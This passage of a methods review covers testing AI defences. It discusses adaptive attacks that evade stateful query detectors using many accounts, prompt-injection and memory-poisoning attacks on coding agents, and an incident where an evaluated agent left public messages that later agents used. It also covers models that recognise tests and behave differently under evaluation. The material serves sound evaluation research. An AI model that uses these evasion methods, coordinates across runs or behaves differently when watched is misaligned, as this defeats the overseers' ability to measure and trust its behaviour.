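Feng and colleagues beat the 2019 detector with ordinary, non-adaptive attacks, which succeeded on 98% to 100% of images using between 2 and 21 accounts. The detector still worked as well as before. In both studies, most attacks got only about 50 queries out of each account, and a detector with $k=50$ cannot raise an alarm any sooner. The newer attacks needed fewer queries. One that saw only the classifier's label and had to produce a particular wrong answer needed 1,063 queries and 21 accounts, compared with 14,720 and 288 for the more efficient attack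 in 2019. The comparison is approximate because the two studies measured the size of the alterations differently. An estimate of how many queries and accounts an attacker needs can therefore become outdated even if nobody finds a flaw in the defence.

A stricter threshold helped Blacklight only a little. It raised the false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and all six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In most cases, the adaptive attacks needed fewer than 10,000 queries, and Feng and colleagues estimated the extra cost to the attacker at $18 or less per image.

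### Detectors since 2023

Several teams have since reported detectors that withstand this strategy. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that its detector caught six attacks that used the strategy within three queries on average and reduced their success rate to 0%. According to the review published with *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), a defence that links each query to its most similar predecessor also withstood ordinary and adaptive attacks.

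Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added a second check to reduce false alarms. The classifier's confidence tends to drift over the course of an attack, because each query depends on earlier answers, but it should not drift over a series of similar but harmless images. Their detector caught practically all queries from five attacks, with an average false alarm rate of 6% or less, and they also call it robust to the 2023 strategy. But Feng and colleagues designed that strategy to get past similarity checks, so its failure is weak evidence that the new check would withstand an attacker who knew about it. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight, one of the older detectors, detected almost every run of the rival attacks but missed a randomised variant of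 the paper's own new attack.

The most useful result for testers is that ordinary traffic can trigger many false alarms in Blacklight. Feng and colleagues had measured a false alarm rate of 0.2% on about a million varied images. When Lee and colleagues mixed 2,000 stills from cameras with 5,000 other images, the rate was 31% on one dataset and 42% on another, mostly because of the stills. Tuning the detector removed these false alarms but lowered average detection from 97% to 67% on the first dataset and from 91% to 54% on the second. An operator whose customers upload security footage would probably have to use the tuned version, so a test of the default settings would overstate the protection those customers get.

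### When a new account is not a fresh start

Language models have a version of the same problem. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of harmful projects split into requests that each look harmless. Only a defence that keeps a record of earlier requests could detect the project. A tester who cleared the history after every request would leave such a defence with nothing to detect, and might wrongly conclude that it was useless.

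Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that keeps this kind of history across accounts. It groups similar requests from different users, and when a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reviews the requests together. In simulated traffic, it caught attacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than a monitor that reviewed each conversation separately. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks during a two-month exercise, because the attackers reused variants of the same attack in several accounts.

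A team that sends ten variants of one jailbreak from ten new accounts is therefore not running ten fresh trials against this monitor. Real attackers who reuse their material would face the same obstacle, but the first variant shows what would happen to someone who had never attacked the service. The simulation included 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as the share of harmless traffic grew. On a service with millions of users, related attacks would probably be harder to pick out.

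### The attacker's history and the tester's

A history counts as part of the defence if a real attacker would create it too. Someone who needs 1,000 similar queries to find a working input will leave 1,000 similar queries in the store. But a tester often creates a history that no single attacker would, for example by running twelve attack methods from one company account. By the last method, the account may have a long record of alerts that a real attacker using only that method would not start with.

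This can also make one of two equally effective attacks look better. Suppose a tester has 100 finished inputs, 50 made by method A and 50 by method B, and each would succeed from a fresh account. The inputs form ten groups of near-copies, each with five from A and five from B. For each account, the detector accepts the first four inputs from a group and rejects the rest. If the tester uses one account and sends all of A's inputs first, A succeeds 40 times out of 50, or 80%, and B never succeeds. If B's inputs go first, the results are swapped. In random order, each method averages 40%, and with a fresh account for every input, both reach 100%.

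The same history could lead a developer to credit an unrelated change. If the tester tries method A, the developer installs a new filter, and the tester then tries method B from the same account, the success rate drops from 80% to 0% even if the filter does nothing.

### The same attack after a harmless session

Agents that save information between sessions can carry the effects of one attack into the next. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each running on two models. The researchers planted a harmful instruction in files that the agent uses as memory, then gave it an ordinary task during which it might follow the instruction. After a harmless session on another task, they repeated the attack with the same or a very similar task. The agent kept its files throughout, and each sequence ran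 ten times. The study doesn't cover how the instruction would get into the files, and the researchers found it difficult to make the agents put it there.

The table shows how often each attack succeeded the first time and when repeated.

| Model | Expose a private key | Install a vulnerable package | Recommend a certain credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% → 100% | 80% → 10% | 10% → 0% |
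| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% → 0% | 70% → 90% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 40% → 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 80% → 10% | 100% → 90% |

State carried over from the first session seems to have helped the attacker in Haiku's case. The agent had written the harmful code into a project file during that session, and Gadgil and colleagues suggest that finding the code already there made the agent less suspicious the second time.

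The sharp drops for the package attack are weak evidence of improved resistance, because the package was already on the machine and Haiku and GPT-5.5 had little reason to install it again. The test recorded a failed attack even though the attacker had already achieved their goal in the earlier session and the user was still exposed.

GPT-5.2's drop from 30% to 0% on the key attack has a more encouraging explanation. The agent deleted the planted instruction in all ten sequences, and in at least some of them it wrote itself a rule against code that reads secrets. The defence adapted during testing, and a user who keeps the same files would benefit from that. But the 0% figure does not apply to a user whose agent is meeting the attack for the first time. Opus refused to expose the key in every session but never removed the instruction, so a later session on a weaker model might follow it.

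Each sequence was run only ten times, so small changes could be chance. In four batches where the package attack came first, GPT-5.5 installed the package in 80%, 80%, 50% and 40% of sessions. Opus's rise from 70% to 90% is therefore not good evidence of carry-over, especially since Opus also installed the package in 90% of sessions in another batch where the attack ran only once.

The effect of a different earlier attack is harder to dismiss. In the four batches where the package attack came first, Opus installed the package in 31 of 40 sessions and GPT-5.5 in 25 of 40. When the key attack came first, neither model installed it in any of ten sessions. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that resisting the key attack may have made the models warier of other planted text. A tester who ran the key attack first would have reported both models as immune to the package attack, which usually works on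 them.

### Checks for carry-over

The most direct check is to give each trial a fresh identity and a fresh memory. That means a new account, an empty conversation and the original memory files, as well as a detector store restored to its starting contents. Changing the account alone is not enough when the defence shares its history across users. Testers without access to the store can ask the operator to restore it, or report that some shared state may remain. (Files and services outside the defence need their own reset, as the next section explains.)

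What counts as a trial depends on the attack. If the attacker sends one finished email, the tester should reset the defence after each email. If the attacker searches for a working email, the whole search is one trial, and the defence should keep its history until the search ends. Resetting after every query would disable the protection that a stateful detector offers.

When full resets are impractical, the tester should randomise the order of the attacks separately for each repetition. This stops one method from always going last, but it doesn't remove the carry-over, as the 40% average in the example with methods A and B shows. Plotting the success rate against position in the sequence can reveal the remaining carry-over. If attacks of every kind work less often towards the end, something in the system has probably changed.

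A simple way to check whether the defence has changed during testing is to repeat the first successful attack at the end. An attack that works 60% of the time against a fresh defence will fail a single repeat 40% of the time even if nothing has changed. Five independent repeats would all fail by chance only about 1% of the time, so five failures suggest a real change. To help find the cause, the tester can make some of the repeats from the old account and some from a new one. If the attack works only from the new account, the obstacle is probably tied to the old one. Failure from both may be due to history the defence keeps across accounts, or to another change in the service. An exact repeat can also fail because the defence has stored that particular input, so the tester can also repeat a different attack that worked at the start.

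Finally, the report should give separate results for first contact and sustained attack. The first-contact result is the share of attacks that work from a fresh state, which is the relevant measure if someone sends a finished attack once. The sustained result is the share of goals an attacker reaches within a stated budget, reported with the accounts, queries and time used. In the 2019 study, the more efficient unmodified attack had a sustained success rate of 100%, with an average of 14,720 queries and 288 detections. For an agent with memory, the report should also record whether the harmful instruction or its effects remained after the last session, because a repeated attack can fail on a machine that the first one has already compromised.

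## Environments that are not fully restored

Even if a tester restores the defence before every trial, an earlier trial can affect a later one by changing the environment, which includes files, databases, running programs, passwords, accounts and online services. For example, an injected email can make an agent forward a document only if the document still exists, the mail account still works and the mail service accepts the request.

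### Attacks without a target

Suppose a folder holds 40 contracts, and each of 40 attacks tries to make the agent delete a different one. Each attack has a 75% chance of working, so the first round deletes about 30 contracts. The developer then installs a filter that does nothing, and the tester repeats the attacks without restoring the folder. About 30 attacks no longer have a target, and seven or eight of the other ten succeed. The attack success rate drops from 75% to about 19%, so the filter appears to have cut successful attacks by three quarters.

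This result depends on the scoring program comparing the folder before and after each run. If the program only checks whether the contract is missing at the end, it counts the 30 old deletions as new successes and reports about 94%. The same leftover deletions can make a useless filter look good or harmful, depending on the scoring rule.

Other leftovers can block attacks. An attack that relies on a password fails if an earlier run changed that password. If an outsider already owns a project, an attack that tries to add them to it changes nothing. A program from an earlier run may still be using a file that the next run needs.

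No study seems to have measured how much stronger a defence looks when the environment is not fully restored, so this effect is inferred from the mechanism. The closest evidence is Gadgil and colleagues' repeated package attack, but they did not compare a defended system with an undefended one.

### Final results and separate runs

Casheekar and Tangirala set two conditions for counting a run as one finished trial. Outcome finality means that nothing later can change the recorded result. Separation between runs means that no run can change another's relevant starting conditions or result.

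A test can produce final results without keeping its runs separate, and the reverse is also possible. If the tester waits until a queued email has gone out, the result is final, but the email may still be in the outbox when the next run starts. Giving every run its own mail server keeps the runs separate, but a tester who scores a run before the email goes out will still miss it. Whether a result is final also depends on what the tester is trying to establish. A tester who checks the outbox when the run stops can establish that an email was there, but not that the attacker eventually received it.

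Casheekar and Tangirala's replay tested both conditions without a language model, using fixed tool calls based on AgentDojo tasks. One call sent a local service a request to write a value. The service accepted the request and wrote the value after a delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, with 50 runs for each delay. Because the agent's actions never varied, any difference in the results came from how the test scored the runs or treated the service.

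The test of separation used pairs of runs in which the first requested a write and the second began with fresh task data. The second run succeeded if, at scoring, the service still held the value that run had started with.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Score when the run stops | 50 successes in 200 runs |
| Wait for the write, then score | 200 successes in 200 runs |
| Cancel unfinished writes, confirm the cancellation, then score | 50 successes in 200 runs |
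| Both runs in a pair share the service | Second run changed in 150 of 200 pairs |
| Each run has separate storage | Second run changed in none of 200 pairs |
| Wait for the write, restore the service and check it | Second run changed in none of 200 pairs |

The second run also never changed when the first run wrote nothing. In another control, where every write finished before the service replied, immediate scoring agreed with later scoring.

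In the 50 pairs without a delay, the second run's setup overwrote the first run's value, so the second run started from the correct value. In the other 150 pairs, the first run's write arrived after the setup and replaced the new starting value. Setting the correct value before a run is therefore not enough if an operation from an earlier run is still pending.

Early scoring reduces the power of an attack. If the attack beats a weak defence with probability $q$, and its effect appears before scoring with probability $f$, the test records a success with probability $qf$. With $q=0.9$ and $f=0.25$, the proportion in the replay, the power is 0.225. One recorded failure then raises a tester's confidence that the defence is strong from 50% to about 56%. If the effect always appeared before scoring, the same failure would raise it to about 91%.

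A defence could reduce $f$ without stopping any attacks. Suppose a mail service delivers each email after 8 seconds, and the tester scores the run 10 seconds after the agent sends the email. If a filter spends 5 seconds inspecting each email and then approves it, the email arrives after 13 seconds, and the tester records every successful attack as a failure. Scoring the same runs again an hour later would reveal the error.

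Cancelling unfinished operations makes the result final but may also change it. If a tester cancels a queued email to avoid harm, the attacker never receives it, but in a real attack no tester would be there to cancel it. The tester should therefore count cancelled emails separately from those the defence stopped. A simulated mail service avoids the problem because the tester can safely let the email arrive.

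Casheekar and Tangirala built the delays and the shared service into their tests, so the counts don't show how common these errors are. The tests also included no attack or defence.

### Resets in ten published protocols

Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed public papers and documentation for ten agent benchmarks to find out whether readers could check for such problems. These included WebArena, in which agents use websites; OSWorld, in which they use desktop programs; and Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

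| Matter covered by the documents | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the benchmark resets state or deliberately keeps it | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| What happens to unfinished operations | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence that runs are separate | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Most benchmarks describe a reset, but far fewer explain what it covers or how it is checked. OSWorld, for example, restores its virtual machine from a saved copy before each task, but its documentation doesn't show that this also resets services outside the machine. A tester who adds an email account hosted elsewhere would need to reset it separately.

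Six benchmarks don't report how they handle work that is still running when the agent stops. This issue doesn't arise in two others, because their tools finish each change to the data before returning.

Casheekar and Tangirala chose the ten benchmarks in their review for what they could illustrate, and only one person coded the documents. Software may also have a safeguard that its documents don't describe. The counts therefore support a complaint about documentation, but they can't be used to estimate how many published scores are wrong.

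### A scorer that left the answer behind

τ-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers by changing records in a database, was one of the three benchmarks with explicit evidence of separate runs. It rebuilds the database between runs. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a reset fault within a single run, which such rebuilding does not prevent.

τ-bench's scoring code records the database state the agent left, resets the database, carries out a reference solution and compares the two final states. The score is correct, but the code leaves the database in the reference solution's final state. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own program, which does not read the database again. But Chen's test program scored each run separately after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution's result with itself. An agent that said goodbye without changing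 anything could therefore pass the database check.

Chen's records covered 4,320 runs by four agents. To correct them, Chen repeated each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database and compared the final state with the reference. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool responses exactly. The fault could not have affected the 137 runs that had stopped at the step limit, and the replay confirmed all of their results.

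The error affected some agents more than others. Correcting it lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 98.0% to about 64%, which moved it from first place to third. Qwen3.7-Plus dropped from 97.7% to 73.1% and took first place. In both rankings, the leader's margin over second place was small enough to be chance. But the corrected scores show a clear gap between Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash that was not visible in the original scores.

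The fault in this study made agents look better at ordinary tasks, but a similar fault in a test of a defence could make attacks look less successful. Suppose a scoring program first checks whether the agent completed the user's task, then checks whether the attacker transferred money. If the first check replaces the agent's database with the reference solution, it also erases the attacker's transfer. The second check will then record a failed attack whatever the defence did. Nobody has reported this case, but a program that scores both tasks in sequence could easily produce it.

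Chen suggests two easy checks. The tester can score the same finished run twice and require the same verdict, or check that the database still holds the agent's final state after the session ends. Chen tested a larger set of checks, including these two, by planting faults in the scoring code. The full set caught 54 of the 57 fault-and-target combinations that probes could distinguish from correct code. Chen wrote the faults, so this result does not measure how often the checks would catch unknown ones. The method also did not transfer to a second benchmark, where an outside program could not reconstruct the reference state.

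### The same task from a used starting state

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a used environment can change an agent's results. They had coding agents attempt tasks from two benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, and kept 198 final states in which an agent had declared its work complete although hidden tests still failed. Five other agents attempted the same tasks, once from a clean start and once from each leftover state. The request, hidden tests and time limit stayed the same, and nobody told the agents about the earlier attempt.

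The table shows success rates from clean starts, followed by those from used starts.

| Agent | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% → 20.0% | 47.6% → 14.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% → 30.6% | 33.3% → 12.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 68.9% → 15.4% | 38.1% → 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% → 33.5% | 71.4% → 36.5% |
| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% → 13.0% | 42.9% → 20.6% |

Starting from a used state lowered the agents' scores by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 20.6 to 34.9 points on Terminal-Bench. Scores fell this much even though many of the used states were nearly correct. The median used state on DeepSWE already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

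The agents tended to accept the earlier work as finished. In 59% to 88% of failed attempts on DeepSWE, depending on the agent, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. Gemini 3.8 Flash once inspected the inherited work, ran the available tests and submitted it without changing a file. When it started from scratch, it passed all 11 hidden tests that the inherited work had failed.

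An agent might also leave an attacker's task unfinished if it finds signs that the task is already complete. For example, an earlier run might have prepared an email to the attacker without sending it, and the next agent might assume it was sent. But Li and colleagues studied leftovers from ordinary work on the same task, not from attacks. They also selected states that looked finished but were wrong, which are probably more misleading than a random leftover. Their figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much leftovers would lower an attack's success rate.

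A tester should not always start with an empty environment, because real environments have often been used. A real mailbox contains years of messages and half-finished drafts, which may help or hinder an attacker, but it doesn't normally contain the effects of 80 earlier test attacks. A good reset can restore a realistic, cluttered mailbox, as long as every trial starts with the same one.

Restoring only part of the environment can create a new problem. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after they changed a database, then varied whether the change was still there and whether the agent's record contained a success or a failure message. Two models continued from 65 such points, and the table shows how often they completed the whole task.

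| Message in the agent's record | Change absent | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The agents did better when the message matched the database. If a tester restores the database but not the conversation, the agent may have a success message for a change that no longer exists. The study's success rate was lowest in that condition. An agent under attack might similarly skip a harmful step because its record shows the step as already done. The wording of the messages may account for part of the difference, because the failure message explicitly stated that no data had changed, while the success message was the service's ordinary reply.

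### Runs connected through the internet

Using a fresh virtual machine for each run does not guarantee that runs stay separate if the agents can use the internet. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 cyber evaluations in isolated virtual machines that were deliberately given internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

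The agents had not escaped from their virtual machines, and restoring those machines would not have removed the messages. The message also offered to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. Some runs took place at the same time, and a reset between runs would have come too late for those runs.

The evaluation measured what the agents could do and did not test a defence. It shows that supposedly separate runs were connected, but not how much this changed their scores. It is still a useful warning for testers who count such runs as independent. If one agent's success helps ten others succeed, the eleven successes are weaker evidence about a typical first attempt than they appear. A series of failures would be misleading in the same way if something left behind by one agent obstructed later ones.

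### Verifying a reset

In a verified reset, the tester first waits until the service reports that each pending operation has completed, failed or been permanently cancelled. An acknowledgement of the request is not enough. In the replay by Casheekar and Tangirala, the service acknowledged every delayed write before carrying it out. If the old value had been restored at that point, the write would have overwritten it.

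Between attacks, the tester restores everything the next attack could depend on. Copying files back may not be enough, because a running program can hold information that no file contains. For Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues saved complete machine states, including running programs, and started each trial from an independent copy. Another method is to run each trial in a new container, which is an isolated environment for running software. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) describes 1,200 attack trials run this way, so the method can be practical for fairly large tests. The tester still has to reset any services outside the container separately.

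After restoring the environment, the tester reads its state and compares it with a reference. For the mail agent, this could mean comparing the messages, contacts, permissions and passwords, and checking that the outgoing queue is empty. Some differences, such as in the current time, are harmless, but a tester who excludes a field from the comparison should be able to explain why that field can't affect the attack.

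Restorations sometimes fail. After human reviewers had approved 207 candidate states, Li and colleagues rejected nine because they could not rebuild them, could not use them or no longer obtained a valid failing result. The nine were 4 of the 37 whole-machine states and 5 of the 170 code repositories. If a network or container fault interrupted a trial, they restarted it from a fresh copy instead of recording a failure. Testers should do the same with attacks, because a container crash is not evidence about the defence.

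The tester can also check a restored copy by running it. For each saved state, Pakhomov and colleagues restored five copies and let the original environment continue alongside them. They carried out the same scripted actions in all six and required identical final states and scores. All 200 states tested on one benchmark passed, as did all 20 on another. The 95% intervals allow a failure rate of up to about 2% on the first benchmark and 17% on the second, so the second result is weaker evidence that restoration is reliable.

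They also re-ran the recorded code from all 1,040 runs in the database experiment. Every run received the same score again, and 1,037 ended with an identical database. The other three differed only in a randomly chosen delivery time. The restored copies did not include the memory of the program that ran the agent's code, so that program started afresh in every run. This was the same in all conditions and could not favour any of them, but it means the results apply to an agent resuming work after a restart.

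Replaying an agent's recorded actions tests the environment, not the agent's decisions. Suppose the eightieth attack in a series fails, and the tester suspects that something left over from earlier trials blocked it. A replay will probably fail too, because the recording contains no harmful action. The tester instead has to run the attack several more times from a restored copy of the environment, letting the agent choose its actions each time. If the attack now often works, something left over probably did block it.

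Separating the search for an attack from its final test is also useful when an attacker needs many attempts to find one that works. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of prompt injection. After searching for an effective injection, the toolkit places the chosen text in the original environment and runs the whole task. The final result therefore comes from a complete run with the finished attack, whereas the search may have taken shortcuts or left changes in the environment.

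Casheekar and Tangirala propose an open-effects record to track what a run may leave behind. Each entry identifies an operation or resource that may outlast the run, the system that controls it and a way to look it up later, such as a job number. It also gives the latest known status and any way another run could encounter the effect. For a queued email, the entry would include the message number and whether the mail service had delivered it. An empty record doesn't prove that nothing remains, because the software that fills it in may have missed something.

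If a service cannot be fully restored between runs, the tester can give each run its own account and storage, or treat connected runs as a single unit in the analysis. If the service cannot be observed for long enough to determine an attack's outcome, that attack should stay in the results as unresolved. For example, if 6 of 200 attacks succeeded and 20 are unresolved, the attack success rate per attempt is between 3% and 13%. Counting the unresolved attacks as failures would give 3%, the most favourable figure for the defence.

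## Defences that recognise a test

A tester can reset the defence and its environment before every trial and still get a misleading result, because the test may look different from ordinary use. A test-aware defence behaves differently when there are signs of a test, whether or not anyone designed it to.

This can happen in several ways with the mail agent. A filter may block a test email because its training data included the same email. A detector may block it because the email has patterns typical of a standard search program. Or the language model may handle the email with extra care because a made-up company name and an unrealistically tidy inbox suggest an evaluation.

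None of these requires an intent to deceive. A filter that has learned the wording of old attacks has no intentions, and a language model can learn to refuse test-like requests simply because its training rewarded refusing similar ones.

Other industries offer deliberate examples. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full emission controls during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Independent road measurements had first revealed the gap. In the same year, three antivirus testing organisations found that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them products with a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, switched on, although it was switched off in the versions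 most users received. Because the company itself gave testers a different configuration, the program didn't have to recognise a test. In both cases, the remedy was to test the product customers had, under the conditions in which they used it.

### Filters that have seen the test prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten safety filters on 1,445 prompts, some from public benchmarks and some new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. These figures imply that only about a tenth of the prompts were new, which is why the overall score is still high. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

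The new prompts may also have been harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. A cleaner comparison would be to rewrite each public prompt while keeping its meaning. If a filter blocks 95% of the originals and 50% of the rewrites, and both sets work equally well against the unfiltered model, the filter depends heavily on the original wording. It may have memorised the prompts or learned phrases that are common in public attacks.

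Training can have this effect even if it never includes the exact test prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat in its coding tasks and misbehaved elsewhere as a result. After more safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

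### Trapdoors that catch a standard search

A defence can also recognise the result of an attack search. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020), Shan, Wenger and colleagues planted weaknesses, called trapdoors, in image classifiers. They added a particular pattern to some training images and trained the classifier to give all of those images the same label, so the pattern became a shortcut to that label. A gradient search looks for the quickest way to change the classifier's answer, so it tends to find the shortcut.

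The defender knows where the shortcut is and can watch for inputs that use it. Let $g(x)$ be the list of numbers that the classifier computes internally for an image $x$, and let $S$ be the average of these lists over images that contain the trapdoor pattern. The detector rejects a new image $x'$ if the two lists point in nearly the same direction:

$$\frac{g(x')\cdot S}{\lVert g(x')\rVert\,\lVert S\rVert}>t$$

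The threshold $t$ determines how many ordinary images the detector rejects by mistake. Unlike detectors that compare each query with earlier ones, this one can catch the first image an attacker sends.

Suppose an attacker can change two features of an image. Each unit added to feature A raises the wrong label's score by 1, and each unit added to feature B, the trapdoor, raises it by 10. A search that follows the gradient moves ten units along B for every unit along A, and the detector rejects the result. If the attacker holds B fixed and the allowed change to the image is large enough, the search can still reach the wrong label through A. The trapdoor diverts the standard search from the original weakness but doesn't remove it.

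Shan and colleagues reported that their detector caught several leading attacks with high accuracy. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes a later attack on the basic version of the detector. It reduced the detection rate to 0% while keeping changes to the images within the limits of the original threat model. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.02. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so at 0.02 the detector almost always gave the ordinary image the higher score.

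The break was partial because Shan and colleagues had changed the defence in their final paper to resist this attack. A trapdoor can still be useful in deployment because it stops attackers who run standard attack programs. But a test that uses only those programs mostly measures how well the trapdoor attracts them.

### When recognition changes the score

A language model can recognise the occasion as well as the attack. To see how much this could distort a test, let $a$ be the attack success rate when the model doesn't think it is being tested, and $b$ the rate when it does. Suppose that it recognises a test with probability $d$ and mistakes real use for a test with probability $e$. If recognition doesn't depend on how strong the particular attack is, the difference between the success rates in real use and in the test is

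$$\big[(1-e)a+eb\big]-\big[(1-d)a+db\big]=(d-e)(a-b)$$

With $a=40\%$, $b=10\%$, $d=0.8$ and $e=0.2$, attacks succeed 16% of the time in the test and 34% of the time in real use. The gap disappears if the model can't tell tests from real use ($d=e$), or if it behaves the same in both ($a=b$), even when it can tell them apart perfectly. Researchers therefore have to measure both how well a model recognises tests and how much recognition changes its behaviour.

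A test can also make a defence look weaker than it is. A model may do something harmful because it classifies the situation as a simulation with no real consequences.

### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise tests by showing them the record of a conversation or an agent's work and asking whether it came from a test. It used 413 records from evaluations, including some evaluations that developers use for current models, and 333 from real use, including public chats and coding sessions that users had shared.

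The wording of the question matters, so the researchers wrote or collected 20 versions. One asks directly whether the interaction was an evaluation, while another asks whether a subtly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. For each model, they tried every set of up to five questions on a fifth of the records and kept the set that worked best. A record's score is the share of those questions for which the model's answer indicates a test.

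Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. An AUROC of 0.89 means that Claude Opus 4.6 would score a randomly chosen test record higher than a randomly chosen real one about 89% of the time. The newest model tested from each of the three commercial developers did better than the older ones. Several newer models have since come out and may well recognise tests even more reliably.

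Li and colleagues also found that these figures depend on which models produced the real records. In a separate experiment, six models judged real conversations from all six. Every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model produced a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it should have explained none. A benchmark whose real records came mostly from one developer's models could therefore make models look better or worse at recognising tests than they are, and could change which models rank highest.

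The researchers regard their results as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This reasoning depends on the model answering honestly, which nobody has checked. The results also don't show how often a model doing an ordinary task considers whether it is being tested.

Smaller open models are worse at recognising a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 500 chat records, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in an earlier study. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family.

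Many of the successes depended on format. Test questions often have a recognisable layout, such as a list of answers to choose from, and chat messages rarely do. Nayan and colleagues therefore used a set of 5,733 prompts that included test questions in a casual style and real requests in a benchmark style. The highest AUROC on this set was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's score dropped from 0.676 on the ordinary records to 0.508, which is practically chance. The model had learned what benchmarks look like, and classified real requests with the same layout as tests.

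This result is only partly reassuring for a tester, because a model that reacts to layout can still behave differently in a test that uses that layout. Changing the layout might be enough to remove the difference in such a model, whereas a model that works out the purpose of a task would be harder to fool.

### Where recognition comes from

Some of the clearest evidence that models can learn to recognise tests without anyone planning it comes from OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish copies from different stages of training. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compared two versions trained on the same data, which differ only in that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The longer training roughly doubled how often the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

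Commercial models show similar increases. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that such mentions rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may happen because a model can earn more reward by working out what a grader scores highly, and then does the same in safety tests. That would make recognition a by-product of ordinary training, but the comparisons don't establish the cause.

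### Does a model behave differently when it thinks it is being tested?

The obvious approach is to compare responses that mention a test with responses that don't. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) did this with Qwen3-32B and a set of harmful requests called FORTRESS. The researchers picked the 55 requests that most often led the model to mention a test, and had it answer each one 500 times. They then sorted the responses by what the model said the user was testing, either its capabilities (such as following complicated instructions) or its safety (such as whether it would refuse).

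| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Share of responses | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of capabilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test, without saying of what | 4.0% | 77.2% |

(The researchers excluded the remaining 2.4% because the responses were too short to grade.)

The model refused more than twice as often when it mentioned a safety test as when it mentioned no test. A single figure for evaluation awareness would have hidden the difference between 42.6% and 79.8%. But the table doesn't show that thinking about a safety test causes refusals. An especially blatant request could make the model both more suspicious and more likely to refuse, and the kinds of awareness weren't spread evenly across requests.

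To test whether reasoning about being tested affects a model's refusals, researchers can edit its written reasoning and let it continue from there. Zhuang and Aranguri took one response to each of 52 requests in which the model had not mentioned a test. They replaced a sentence of its reasoning with one of 11 statements about being tested, then generated 50 continuations for each. Ten of the 11 statements changed the refusal rate in the direction they had predicted, compared with the plain statement that the user was testing the model. In the main comparison, the refusal rates for a capabilities statement and a safety statement differed by 21.9 percentage points.

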